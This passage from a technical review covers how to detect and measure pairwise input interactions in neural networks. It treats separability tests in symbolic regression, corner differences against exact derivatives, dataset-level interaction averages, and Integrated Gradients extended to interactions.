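| xy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F(x + y), where F is curved | F″ | F″ | F″ | 1/2 |
| x² + y² | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Switching x from metres to millimetres divides f_xy by a thousand and f_xx by a million. Both f_xy² and f_xx f_yy are then a million times smaller, so S stays the same. Changing the units of the output also scales both terms equally. It follows that a single hidden unit σ(w₁x + w₂y) scores 1/2 for any non-zero weights, wherever σ is curved. The raw score of the tanh unit in the previous section fell from −0.73 to −0.14 as the curve levelled off, but S would be 1/2 at both points.

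The normalisation is unreliable when one main effect is a straight line. For 3x + y², both f_xy and f_xx are zero, so S is 0/0. A surrogate would return small errors in place of the zeros, and S would depend on their ratio. If f_xx came out as 0.01 and f_xy as 0.05, S would be 0.11, even though the function is separable. Strong curvature can also hide real coupling. The function x² + y² + 0.6xy has a coupling score of 0.6 everywhere but an S of only 0.08.

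Udrescu and colleagues kept the corner test for plain separability. They use S to look for functions of the form F(g(x) + h(y)), whose interaction a change of scale would remove. For these functions the logarithm of f_x/f_y separates, so they apply S to that logarithm. The program accepts the form if the median of S over the data is below 0.1, a threshold that they chose by trial. An example from their test set is

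z = y√(1 − x²) + x√(1 − y²).

Here the logarithm of f_x/f_y = √(1 − y²)/√(1 − x²) is a function of x plus a function of y, even though the two variables seem entangled in the original formula. For positive x and y with x² + y² < 1, that formula is equivalent to arcsin z = arcsin x + arcsin y. The new program solved all 12 equations that Udrescu and colleagues chose for their hidden structure of this general kind, while the old one solved five.

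The logarithm contains first derivatives of the network, so its second derivatives involve the network's third derivatives. Udrescu and colleagues warn that the test needs smooth activation functions, and they use tanh in their surrogate.

*Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* argues that this test gives false positives for products. If f = F(g(x)h(y)), the ratio f_x/f_y also splits into a factor for x and a factor for y. For positive g and h, the result is correct in a sense, since the product equals exp(ln g + ln h). But the program then has to find formulas for ln g and ln h, which may be longer than those for g and h. It cannot determine from the ratio alone which form is simpler.

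### Products, constants and shared variables

Plain products have a test of their own. If f = g(x)h(y), then ln|f| is a sum, and the mixed derivative of ln|f| is (f f_xy − f_x f_y)/f². Wherever f is non-zero, the condition for a product is therefore

f f_xy − f_x f_y = 0.

The expression equals xy · 1 − y · x = 0 for f = xy and −1 for f = x + y. NestyNet-SR, the program by Ibata and colleagues, evaluates it without taking a logarithm, so the test also works for functions that change sign. The program skips points where f is close to zero.

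An added constant defeats the test. For 1 + xy, the result is (1 + xy) − xy = 1. The remedy is to ask which constant k would make f − k a product. Replacing f by f − k in the condition and solving gives

k = f − f_x f_y / f_xy,

which is 1 at every point for 1 + xy. For a function without this structure, k generally varies from point to point. Ibata and colleagues accept the constant only if its estimates scatter little. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* derives a version with finite steps, in which the corner difference takes the place of f_xy and changes along two sides of the rectangle take the place of f_x and f_y.

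AI Feynman's rules also don't cover sums whose two parts share a variable. In xy² + sin(yz), the three variables can't be divided into two separate groups, because y occurs with both x and z. The coupling score of x and z still reveals the split, because it is zero everywhere. The corner test can also find it if y stays at its actual value while x and z move to their reference values. When the parts share y, they are no longer unique, since any function of y can move from one part to the other without changing the sum. Ibata and colleagues choose between the possible versions by requiring one part to be constant at a reference value. Before fitting anything, they check such a split by comparing a corner difference with the surrogate's error.

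### Corner differences against exact derivatives

*A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* found that estimating a surrogate's coupling score from four corners worked better than computing it by automatic differentiation, even though automatic differentiation gives the score exactly. Khoo, Low and Bressan built 3,744 functions of two or three variables by adding and multiplying twelve simple parts such as n², sin n, eⁿ and 1/(n + 4). Half of the functions were separable. For each function they trained one network with two hidden layers of 26 softplus units, using 30 random values per variable between −3 and 3, a fifth of them for validation. They then computed the coupling between two inputs of each surrogate in eight ways, averaged it over a grid of test points and classified the function as separable if the average was at or below a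 threshold.

Four of the eight methods use corner differences. The first takes every pair of test points as opposite corners of a rectangle, and the second also divides by the rectangle's area. The third and fourth do the same with rectangles that have one corner at the median of the data, which is close to AI Feynman's procedure. The remaining four all compute the exact second derivative, so their results must agree, and they did. One differentiates with respect to x first, one differentiates with respect to y first, one computes the whole input Hessian, and one uses a second network that implements the formula for the derivative.

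Khoo and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it rejected every non-separable function. The only mistakes were therefore separable functions that the method also rejected, and a method that rejected everything would have scored 50 percent. The third column below follows from the accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy | Separable functions found | Time per surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner difference, all pairs | 86.5% | 73% | 48 s |
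| Same, divided by area | 76.5% | 53% | 52 s |
| Corner difference, from the median | 72.6% | 45% | 0.003 s |
| Same, divided by area | 65.7% | 31% | 0.003 s |
| Exact second derivative (four methods) | 63.4% | 27% | 0.003 s; whole Hessian 136 s |

The paper's explanation is that an exact derivative checks only an infinitely small step, and that a non-separable function may have a small derivative at a point. Its example, xy, does not show this, because the coupling score of xy is 1 everywhere, 200 times the threshold of 0.005 for exact derivatives. A better example is 1/((x + 4)(y + 4)), a product of two of the paper's other parts. Its score is only 0.0004 at (3, 3) and averages about 0.02 over the square from −3 to 3. The threshold has to be low to detect weakly coupled functions like this one.

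But a low threshold would do no harm if the surrogates of separable functions scored zero. Every function that the methods missed has a true score of zero, so errors in the surrogate must have raised its score above the threshold. These errors affect the two kinds of test very differently. If a surrogate of a separable function is never wrong by more than 0.01, its corner difference is at most 0.04, however large the rectangle, but the same bound doesn't limit its second derivative. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(10x) sin(10y) never changes the output by more than 0.01, yet its coupling score reaches 1, the same as the score of xy.

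A larger rectangle therefore includes more of the true coupling, while the error stays bounded. For 1/((x + 4)(y + 4)), the corner difference over the whole square is 0.73, far above 0.04. The corner difference is the integral of the surrogate's score, so ripples of opposite sign cancel.

This also explains why dividing by the area makes the results worse. Neighbouring test points are about 0.2 apart, so the smallest rectangles have an area of about 0.04. Dividing an error of 0.04 by the area gives about 1 for these rectangles, but only 0.001 for the largest, which has an area of 36. An average over all rectangles therefore gives far too much weight to the small, unreliable ones. The comparison fits this explanation well but does not test it directly. A direct test would need to compare the surrogates' derivatives with the true ones.

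The accuracies are probably optimistic. The paper describes no separate test set for the thresholds, so the accuracies come from the same 3,744 functions used to set them. A new function with a weaker interaction could be misclassified as separable. The thresholds are also in raw units of output, although the functions range from sin n, which stays between −1 and 1, to eⁿ, which reaches 20. A 1 percent error in an output of 20 is 0.2. AI Feynman avoids this problem by dividing by the typical output and tying its threshold to the surrogate's measured error.

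The authors also do not state whether they dropped the signs of the scores before or after averaging. They must have dropped them at some stage, because the score of x/(y + 4) is negative everywhere and would otherwise fall below any positive threshold. If they averaged first, a function such as x²y could be wrongly judged separable, because its scores cancel on a grid from −3 to 3.

Khoo and colleagues recommend the corner difference from the median when time is short. It is about as fast as a single exact derivative, but it found 45 percent of the separable functions, while the single derivative found 27 percent.

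### How accurate a network's second derivatives are

Training usually fits a network to a function's values without directly constraining its derivatives. In *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on curvature by training ordinary networks on the 120 equations of the AI Feynman benchmark. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and was trained on 15,000 noiseless points. The overall size of the second derivatives was almost exactly right in the median case, but the network's curvature was more than 10 percent too high on 25 equations and 3.3 times that of the true function in the worst case.

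The alternative they propose, NestyNet, is also a network of softplus units fitted only to values. The largest practical difference is the training method. Common methods such as Adam follow the slope of the training error, whereas NestyNet uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which also accounts for how changes in different weights jointly affect the error. According to the third paper in the series, NestyNet with two stacked layers of softplus units improved mixed second derivatives over the ordinary networks by a median factor of about 1,200. The first paper gives 1,376 for the same kind of comparison. Training the ordinary networks further with a better optimiser reduced the advantage to a factor of 370 or 395.

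Such factors give only the ratio between errors, not their size. The first paper also reports percentage errors for one equation with three inputs. NestyNet's errors were 0.04 percent for values, 0.31 percent for first derivatives and 1.1 percent for second derivatives, so even this surrogate was nearly 30 times less accurate in its second derivatives than in its values. A Gaussian process, a standard method for smooth interpolation, did about equally well on the same 5,000 points, with errors of 0.03, 0.25 and 1.2 percent. For small, smooth problems, accurate second derivatives do not require a new kind of network. Ibata and colleagues prefer their network because the computation needed for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points.

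Their analysis of the errors may also help explain why corner differences did so well. Apart from effects at the edge of the domain, a general inequality limits the error in the first derivatives to the geometric mean of the errors in the values and in the second derivatives. Equality would require an error with a single wavelength, like the ripple above. A ripple of height δ with k/2π waves per unit of length has a slope of size δk, which is the geometric mean of its height and its curvature, of size δk². Of 360 fits, 356 came within a factor of two of equality. The surrogates' errors thus behaved much like ripples with one dominant wavelength, and such errors largely cancel over a wide rectangle. These networks had far more data than those of Khoo and colleagues, so the finding makes cancellation plausible in the latter but doesn't prove it.

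### Recovering formulas, with and without noise

Ibata and colleagues turned to better surrogates because ordinary networks had produced false splits and missed real ones. One wrong split spoils the search that follows. As a rule of thumb, they warn that testing for a zero mixed derivative becomes unreliable once the entries of the input Hessian have errors of about 10 percent.

With NestyNet as its surrogate, their program recovered all 120 equations exactly from noiseless data, which no program had done before on this benchmark. It used 2,000 points for training and 2,000 for validation, along with the physical units of every variable. The median time was six minutes on a single processor core.

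One of the equations is the energy of a magnetic moment μ in a field with components B_x, B_y and B_z, which is μ√(B_x² + B_y² + B_z²). The product test separates μ from the three components. Writing B for the length of the field, the derivative with respect to μ is B, the derivative with respect to B_x is μB_x/B, and the mixed derivative is B_x/B. Both terms of the product test are therefore μB_x, and their difference is zero. The test does not separate the field components from each other, but the program detects that the gradient with respect to the field always points along the field, so the energy depends on the field only through its length. This leaves two functions of one variable, both easy to identify.

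A second experiment suggests how much the splitting contributes. Ibata and colleagues ran a formula search with exact values of the function, but without the surrogate or the steps that split the problem. It solved all 16 equations with one or two inputs, but only one of the ten with six inputs, while the full program solved all ten. But the full program also had a library of rules for rewriting formulas, so the difference is not due to splitting alone.

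The method solved fewer equations as noise increased. It solved 105 of the 120 equations when the noise was 0.1 percent of the output's standard deviation, 94 at 1 percent, and 56 at 10 percent. A version that used more data and five to eight times the computation solved 62 at 10 percent, but did worse than the standard version at 1 percent.

AI Feynman 2.0 solved 73 of 100 equations with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The two results are hard to compare because the noise in this test did not scale with the output. Much of the program's robustness also comes from a step after the splitting, where it keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. A doubtful candidate therefore does not immediately displace the others.

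Without a surrogate to smooth the data, much less noise causes failures. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* estimates derivatives from differences between noisy values. Its method failed to split 23 formulas without noise, 37 with noise of up to 10⁻⁷, and 113 with noise of up to 10⁻⁵. AI Feynman's rules went from 41 failures to 141. The estimates are this sensitive because dividing the corner difference by the area of a tiny square amplifies the noise. With sides of 0.01, an error of 10⁻⁵ at each corner can change the estimated coupling score by 0.4.

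According to that paper, noise should often hide splits but rarely create false ones, because random errors are unlikely to satisfy an exact condition across the whole domain. Udrescu and colleagues make a similar argument about surrogates that fit the noise. Both arguments assume a strict threshold. A threshold loose enough to accept noisy separable functions will also accept functions with weak interactions, such as 1/((x + 4)(y + 4)). Khoo and colleagues allowed no false splits, and as a result their test with exact derivatives missed nearly three quarters of the separable functions.

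## Housing and bicycle data: from the score at one point to a score for a whole data set

The tests on physical formulas were used to determine whether two variables separate exactly. Analysts seldom need to know this for data on house prices or bicycle rentals, because a trained network usually couples every pair of inputs at least slightly. They want to know which pairs interact most. That requires one number per pair, but the coupling score has a different value for every row of the table.

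Two public data sets recur in this work. California Housing contains house prices by district, with inputs such as longitude, latitude, number of rooms and median income. Bike Sharing contains the number of bicycles rented each hour, with inputs such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. Researchers train a network on each data set to predict the output, then average the network's scores over all the data points.

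### Four ways to average

Let s be the coupling score of one pair of inputs at one data point. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu use the *expected square*, the average of s², and count two variables as interacting if it is above zero. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski compare three other averages in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). The *expected absolute score* is the average of |s|, and the *absolute expected score* is the absolute value of the average of s. For the *grouped average*, a clustering algorithm divides the data into groups of neighbouring points, and the absolute expected scores of the groups are averaged, weighted by group size.

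The function |x₁|x₂ has a score of +1 wherever x₁ is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The first two rows below give the averages when half the data lie on each side of zero. The other rows add two cases for comparison.

| Scores in the data | Expected square | Expected absolute | Absolute expected | Grouped, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on one half, −1 on the other; one group for each half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
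| Same scores; both groups contain equal numbers of each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on 1% of the data, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The absolute expected score does not detect the interaction in |x₁|x₂. The grouped average detects it if the groups happen to split the data where the sign changes. With a single group it equals the absolute expected score, and with one group per data point it equals the expected absolute score.

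But cancellation is also useful, because a trained network's scores contain errors. Suppose two inputs don't interact, but the network's errors make their scores randomly +0.3 or −0.3. The expected absolute score is 0.3 however many data points there are, while the absolute expected score is typically about 0.003 with 10,000 points. Cui and colleagues therefore expect the expected absolute score to miss the fewest real interactions and raise the most false alarms, and the absolute expected score to do the opposite.

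### From a score to a share of the variance

An average score makes it hard to judge how much an interaction matters for the predictions. Variance gives a more useful scale. Subtracting from f its average over x₁ and its average over x₂, then adding back its average over both, leaves g, the part of f due to the interaction. At each point, g equals the average corner difference between that point and all possible opposite corners. If f has further inputs, g also contains every higher-order interaction that involves both x₁ and x₂.

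For independent inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give the inequality

variance of g ≤ C₁C₂ · (average of s²).

Each constant depends on its input's distribution. It equals L²/π² for a uniform distribution over an interval of length L and the variance for a normal distribution.

The proof applies a one-variable inequality twice. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an average of zero, the average of its square is at most 1/π² times the average of its squared slope. For fixed x₂, g averages to zero over x₁, so its average square is at most 1/π² times that of ∂g/∂x₁. This derivative averages to zero over x₂, so its average square is at most 1/π² times that of the mixed derivative. g has the same mixed derivative as f because each term subtracted from or added to f to form g depends on at most one input.

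We can check the bound on the function (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The function averages to zero over either input, so g is the whole function, and its variance is 1/12 · 1/12 = 1/144, or 0.0069. The score is 1 everywhere, so the bound is 1/π⁴, or 0.0103, which is 48 percent above the variance. No constant smaller than 1/π⁴ would work for every function, because for cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂) the variance is 1/4 and the average squared score is π⁴/4, so the bound equals the variance.

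*Integral equalities and inequalities* (Lamboni, 2019) gives a bound that puts less weight on s² near the edges of the interval. For uniform inputs, the bound is one quarter of the average of s² · x₁(1 − x₁) · x₂(1 − x₂). Since x(1 − x) averages 1/6, this gives 1/144 for the product, which is the true value. For the cosines it gives 0.29, above the true value of 0.25, so neither bound is always better. Both are valid, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

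The plain product x₁x₂ also has a score of 1 everywhere and an interaction variance of 1/144. But its main effects raise the total variance to 7/144, so the interaction accounts for only a seventh of it. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018) suggest ignoring an input if the bound on its share of the variance is below, say, 5 percent, and note that the same kind of screening can remove interactions.

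The inequality can rule out an interaction, but it cannot prove that one matters. For example, the ripple 0.01 sin(10x₁) sin(10x₂), used earlier as an example of a surrogate's error, has an average squared score of about a quarter, so the bound on its interaction variance is about 0.003. This is more than a hundred times the actual value.

### Cui and colleagues' test with shuffled prices

Cui and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network to decide whether an average score is large enough to count as evidence of coupling. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. They approximate one with *dropout*, a training method that switches hidden units off at random. They keep switching units off after training, so every run uses a slightly different network. They compute the average score for each of these networks, then take the mean and standard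 deviation of those averages. A pair of inputs counts as significant if the mean is more than two standard deviations from zero.

A linear regression fits the linear main effects, and the network learns the rest, including any curved main effects. Without the regression, a small network might use all its capacity on the main effects, which are usually much stronger than the interactions.

The simulation had 20,000 training points, eight inputs and seven true pairs, among them x₁x₂, x₅/x₆ and log(x₆² + x₇²). Cui and colleagues ranked all 28 possible pairs by their grouped average with 11 groups, while varying the amount of noise. On average, the true pairs ranked nearly as high as in a regression that was given their correct formulas. The grouped average also did better than the weight-based method of Tsang and colleagues; the Lasso, a regression that includes a product term for each pair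 and sets weak coefficients to zero; and the SHAP interaction score, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among inputs and pairs of inputs.

One of the seven true pairs is doubtful. Its formula is max(x₇, x₈), but the paper gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for x₇ and 0.5 to 1.5 for x₈. The maximum would then always be x₈, so the two inputs would not interact. But the methods ranked this pair near the top, so the printed ranges are probably wrong.

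*Learning Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, instead used the corner difference between the lowest and highest values of the two inputs, averaged over the other inputs. On Bike Sharing, its top pair was temperature with humidity, followed by working day with humidity and year with weather. The grouped average in the later version found working day with hour, which makes sense because people ride to and from work on working days and around midday on other days. The older measure may not have ranked this pair among its top three because it compares only the first hour of the day with the last, and few people ride at either time on any day.

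In California Housing, both versions found an interaction between longitude and latitude. The 2019 version scored it at 1.307, with a narrow interval from 1.265 to 1.350. But California runs diagonally across the map, so one corner of the rectangle lies in the Pacific and the opposite corner in Nevada. Neither corner has Californian houses, so the narrow interval only means that the sampled networks extrapolated in similar ways. The 2020 version avoids this problem by averaging scores computed at actual data points.

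The true interactions in real data are unknown, so Cui and colleagues also added artificial ones to the outputs, one at a time, and checked how high each method ranked them. Their method was best or tied for best on the housing and bicycle data. SHAP and the Lasso did better on a third data set, about the energy efficiency of buildings. That data set had only about 600 points, too few to train a good network. SHAP also did well where the added interaction was a simple product.

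The averages differ most clearly in a test with shuffled outputs. Cui and colleagues reassigned the outputs to rows at random and trained on the shuffled data. Shuffling destroys any relation between inputs and output, so every interaction found afterwards is a false alarm. On California Housing, the expected absolute score gave a false alarm for every pair of inputs. The false-alarm rate was 9.7 percent for the grouped average and 1.5 percent for the absolute expected score.

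The criterion for significance explains part of this. An average of absolute values cannot be negative, so its interval contains zero only if the spread is large. Suppose a pair's signed average is normally distributed across the sampled networks, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its absolute value has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the interval runs from −0.41 to 2.00 and contains zero. Averaging the absolute values of three independent variables of this kind keeps the mean at 0.80 but lowers the standard deviation to 0.35, so the interval starts at 0.10. The expected absolute score averages thousands of absolute values, so its interval will almost never contain zero.

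The result shows that zero is the wrong threshold for the expected absolute score, but the score could still rank pairs correctly. A fairer threshold would come from the shuffled data. The 2019 version, which used a different measure, compared each score with the largest score of any pair after shuffling.

Shuffling also destroys the main effects, which may make the test too easy. Friedman and Popescu avoided this problem in 2008. They fit an additive model, which has only main effects, and computed its errors. Then they shuffled these errors among the rows, added them back to the model's predictions, and trained the full model on the resulting outputs. These artificial data contain no interactions, but their main effects are as strong as in the original. Repeating the shuffling and training shows how large an interaction measure can get by chance. The additive model is fit only once, but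 each repetition requires training a new full model. Friedman and Popescu used ten repetitions in their example.

### Whether accurate predictions guarantee accurate scores

Errors in the scores can't be measured directly because nobody knows the true scores, so it would be valuable to have a guarantee that accurate predictions, which are easy to check, imply accurate scores. Cui and colleagues state that, for the grouped average, the total error of the interaction measures is at most a constant times the prediction error. They assume that the true function and the network are both Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes never exceed some fixed limit.

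The appendix to the 2019 version proves the claim for the average corner difference. The claim is correct there if "prediction error" means the largest error anywhere, ε. The corner difference is then wrong by at most 4ε, as with the surrogates for physical formulas. The average error on the data does not give such a bound, because the corners may lie far from any data, as they do for longitude and latitude.

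The claim does not hold for the expected absolute score, which is the grouped average with one group per data point. To see this, add

ε sin(x₁/√ε) sin(x₂/√ε)

to a network's output. This changes no prediction by more than ε. It changes the slope in either input by at most √ε, so the Lipschitz assumption still holds. But the coupling score changes by cos(x₁/√ε) cos(x₂/√ε), whose absolute value averages (2/π)², or about 0.4. If the true score is zero, the network's expected absolute score is about 0.4, whether ε is a hundredth or a millionth.

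A fixed limit on the third derivatives would rule out this ripple for small ε. Even then, the error in the score could be proportional to the cube root of ε, so reducing the prediction error by a factor of 1,000 might reduce the score's error by only a factor of 10.

Signed averages are safer because the ripple's positive and negative scores cancel. Let h be the error in the predictions and p the probability density of the inputs. If p falls smoothly to zero at the edges, integrating by parts once in each input moves both derivatives from h to p:

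average of ∂²h/∂x₁∂x₂ = ∫∫ h · (∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂) dx₁dx₂.

The right-hand side contains the error itself and none of its derivatives, so rapid ripples in it no longer matter. For two independent standard normal inputs, ∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂ equals x₁x₂p. The error in the average score is then the average of x₁x₂h, which cannot exceed the root mean square of h. This is a form of Stein's lemma, which is also useful for ReLU networks. For a uniform density on a rectangle, which ends abruptly at the edges, the error in the average score is the corner difference of h divided by the rectangle's area, so it is at most 4ε for a square with sides of 1.

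Grouping weakens this protection. If ten equal rectangles tile the square, the corner difference of each is still wrong by at most 4ε, but it is divided by an area of only a tenth, so the average score in each rectangle may be wrong by up to 40ε. For ε = 0.01, the limit on the error rises from 0.04 with one group to 0.4 with ten.

These limits apply to averages over the whole distribution, but in practice one averages over a finite sample. A network that has memorised its training data could have small bumps at the training points. Averaging over data not used in training is therefore safer.

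### Coupling that appears during training

*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (October 2025) tracks each input's summed expected absolute scores during training. The networks use ReLU, which the method replaces with softplus when computing derivatives. The main experiment uses synthetic loan data in which only two of the inputs interact. An input with a simple direct effect gained influence early. The scores of the two interacting inputs stayed close to zero for about 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose steeply. The network's accuracy improved as they rose, eventually reaching an R² of 0.99. At the end of training, only the pair designed to interact had a high score. A smaller network reached an R² of only 0.25, and its interaction scores stayed low.

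The false alarms on shuffled data do not explain this result, because those errors affected every pair, while this increase was confined to the right pair and came with better predictions. An increase would be harder to interpret on real data, because a network also becomes more curved when it starts to memorise noise. In the same paper's Bike Sharing experiment, the variance of the first derivatives began to climb sharply around epoch 100 to 120, just as accuracy on held-out data stopped improving. The paper concludes that networks consistently learn simple effects before interactions, but its clearest evidence comes from the one invented data set.

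Another of its experiments shows how large the scores get when the data contain no interactions. It uses two more sets of invented loan data. In one, the length of an applicant's credit history interacts with the number of recent inquiries. The other has no inquiries and no interactions.

| Input | Summed score, data with interaction | Summed score, data without interaction | Average slope, data without interaction |
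|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 0.34 | 0.41 | 23.65 |
| Loan purpose | 0.19 | 0.29 | 6.75 |
| Length of credit history | 2.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Applicant's number (irrelevant) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.52 | not in the data | not in the data |

In the data without interactions, every score is nonzero, so a threshold of zero would produce a false alarm for every input, as it did for every pair in the shuffled housing data. Ranking the scores works much better, since both real interactions score about six times as high as the largest false one. The false scores also increase with the average slope, so the inputs with the strongest main effects have the highest false scores. This pattern is based on only four inputs, but it supports Friedman and Popescu's decision to preserve the main effects when testing for false alarms.

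The paper also tests whether the scores can help improve a simpler model. On further invented data, a linear regression reached an R² of 0.009. In a network trained on the same data, interaction scores were high for the riskiness of the loan's purpose and the number of recent inquiries, and curvature was strong for the ratio of debt to income. Adding the product of the first two and the square of the third as inputs raised the regression's R² to 0.70. This check is useful because it depends on predictions, not on anyone's interpretation of the scores. But the two terms were added together, so the gain from the product alone is unknown.

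Before the analysis, the method converts each input to a rank between 0 and 1 so that differently distributed inputs become comparable, but this conversion could distort its scores. Roustant and colleagues warn that averages of derivatives can become infinite after such a conversion, and give the example of x₁ + x₂ with normally distributed inputs. In the tails, a tiny change in rank corresponds to a large change in the input, so the derivative with respect to the rank grows without limit. For x₁x₂, the coupling score with respect to the ranks contains two factors that grow this way, and a few extreme data points could dominate the average. Dividing each input by its standard deviation, as analysts usually do, does not have this effect.

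### Inputs that move together

On the bicycle data, *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* found strong coupling between the temperature and the "feels-like" temperature. These two inputs are nearly the same number, so the data hardly constrain their coupling score. This makes the result one of the least trustworthy in the paper, although the paper describes it as expected.

Take the extreme case where x₁ = x₂ in every row. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁² then fit the data equally well, but the first has a coupling score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Any other score is possible too. The function

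x₁x₂ + k(x₁ − x₂)²

makes the same predictions on these data for every k, and its score is 1 − 2k. The data determine only how the function curves along the line x₁ = x₂. That curvature is the sum of all four entries of the input Hessian, which is 2 for every function in this example. How the sum divides between the diagonal entries and the coupling score depends on the network and its training.

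Real inputs are rarely identical, but a high correlation has almost the same effect. The product x₁x₂ equals (x₁² + x₂²)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2, and the last term is small when the inputs are close. For normal inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the separable function (x₁² + x₂²)/2 − 0.01 differs from x₁x₂ by about 1 percent of the product's standard deviation, so a little noise in the output would hide the difference.

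Even signed averages lose most of their protection against prediction error when two inputs are highly correlated, because their density p forms a narrow ridge and ∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂ becomes very large. For normal inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the error in the average score can reach √(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) times the root mean square error of the predictions. This factor is 1 for uncorrelated inputs and about 71 for a correlation of 0.99.

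Friedman and Popescu warned that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true function, if its inputs are strongly correlated. They build their models from decision trees, which split the data on one variable after another. To discourage false interactions, they favour splitting again on a variable that the same branch has already used, and they make this preference as strong as they can without reducing accuracy on held-out data. The small extra networks that Tsang and colleagues used for single inputs serve a similar purpose. Both methods favour an explanation without the interaction, but neither can determine from the data whether the interaction is real.

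Correlation also undermines the bound on interaction variance, which requires independent inputs. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) derives bounds from first derivatives that allow dependence within blocks of inputs, as long as the blocks are independent of each other. The paper applies them to a model of river flooding. Each bound is an upper limit on the influence of a whole block, so there is no need to divide the effect between correlated inputs.

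Longitude and latitude would make a natural block in the housing data. They are correlated because of California's diagonal shape, and there is little reason to separate them, since together they describe location. Rotating the coordinate axes would change their coupling score without changing the predictions. The coupling between location and another input is more informative. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* reports that the average number of people per household interacts strongly with both longitude and latitude, which would mean that its effect on prices varies by location.

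## The exclusive-or network: flat regions and integrating along a path

All four averages tried on the housing and bicycle data start from coupling scores at the data points. If a network is flat at every data point, all four are zero, however strongly its inputs interact. This can happen with exclusive-or, a simple function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

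The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives these four values, and its coupling score is −2 everywhere. Switching x₁ on raises the output by 1 if x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is on.

A network can produce the same four values in a very different way. Take two tanh hidden units that both receive the sum of the inputs:

f = ½ tanh(20(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)) − ½ tanh(20(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)).

The output jumps from 0 to 1 as the sum of the two inputs passes 0.5 and drops back to 0 as it passes 1.5. It is correct to eight decimal places at the four data points, but all four lie on flat stretches away from the jumps, where the coupling score's magnitude is below 0.00001. Near the jumps, the score reaches 154. This flatness is called *saturation*. The output is nearly constant around a saturated point, so all derivatives there are close to zero.

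The corner difference does not have this problem. With the four data points as corners, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for both the formula and the network, so both have an average score of −2 over the square. The network's coupling is concentrated in narrow bands that contain no data.

Training tends to saturate a classifier, because the training error keeps falling as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Using the logit as f removes the flatness caused by the final conversion to a probability, but it doesn't help if the hidden units are saturated too, as they are here. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, use an exclusive-or network to criticise methods like that of Cui and colleagues, which evaluate the input Hessian only at the data. They propose adding up the scores along a path to the data point.

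### Integrated Gradients

Their method extends Integrated Gradients, which divides a prediction among individual inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because first derivatives also vanish where a function is flat. In their example, a function of one input rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays at 1. Its derivative at x = 2 is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

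Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′ by moving from x′ to x in a straight line and adding up the derivatives on the way. The *attribution* of input i, meaning its share of the change in output, is

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

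The attributions of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as *completeness*. This follows from the chain rule, because each short step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the derivative with respect to that input times the distance it moves. These changes add up to f(x) − f(x′) over the whole path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

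Other paths from x′ to x would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths can also do this, but may give different attributions. For example, for the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while switching the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

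For the exclusive-or formula at (1,1), again with a baseline of zero, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2α along the path. Its positive and negative parts cancel, so x₁'s attribution is zero, as is x₂'s. At (0,0) both attributions are also zero, because the input equals the baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore can't distinguish two absent inputs from two inputs whose effects cancel.

### Applying the method to itself

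An attribution φᵢ(x) is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it. The result, Γᵢⱼ, is the part of input i's attribution that goes to input j:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ(x′ + β(x − x′)) dβ.

Suppose i and j are different. Changing xⱼ slightly moves the point at fraction α of the path by α times as much, so

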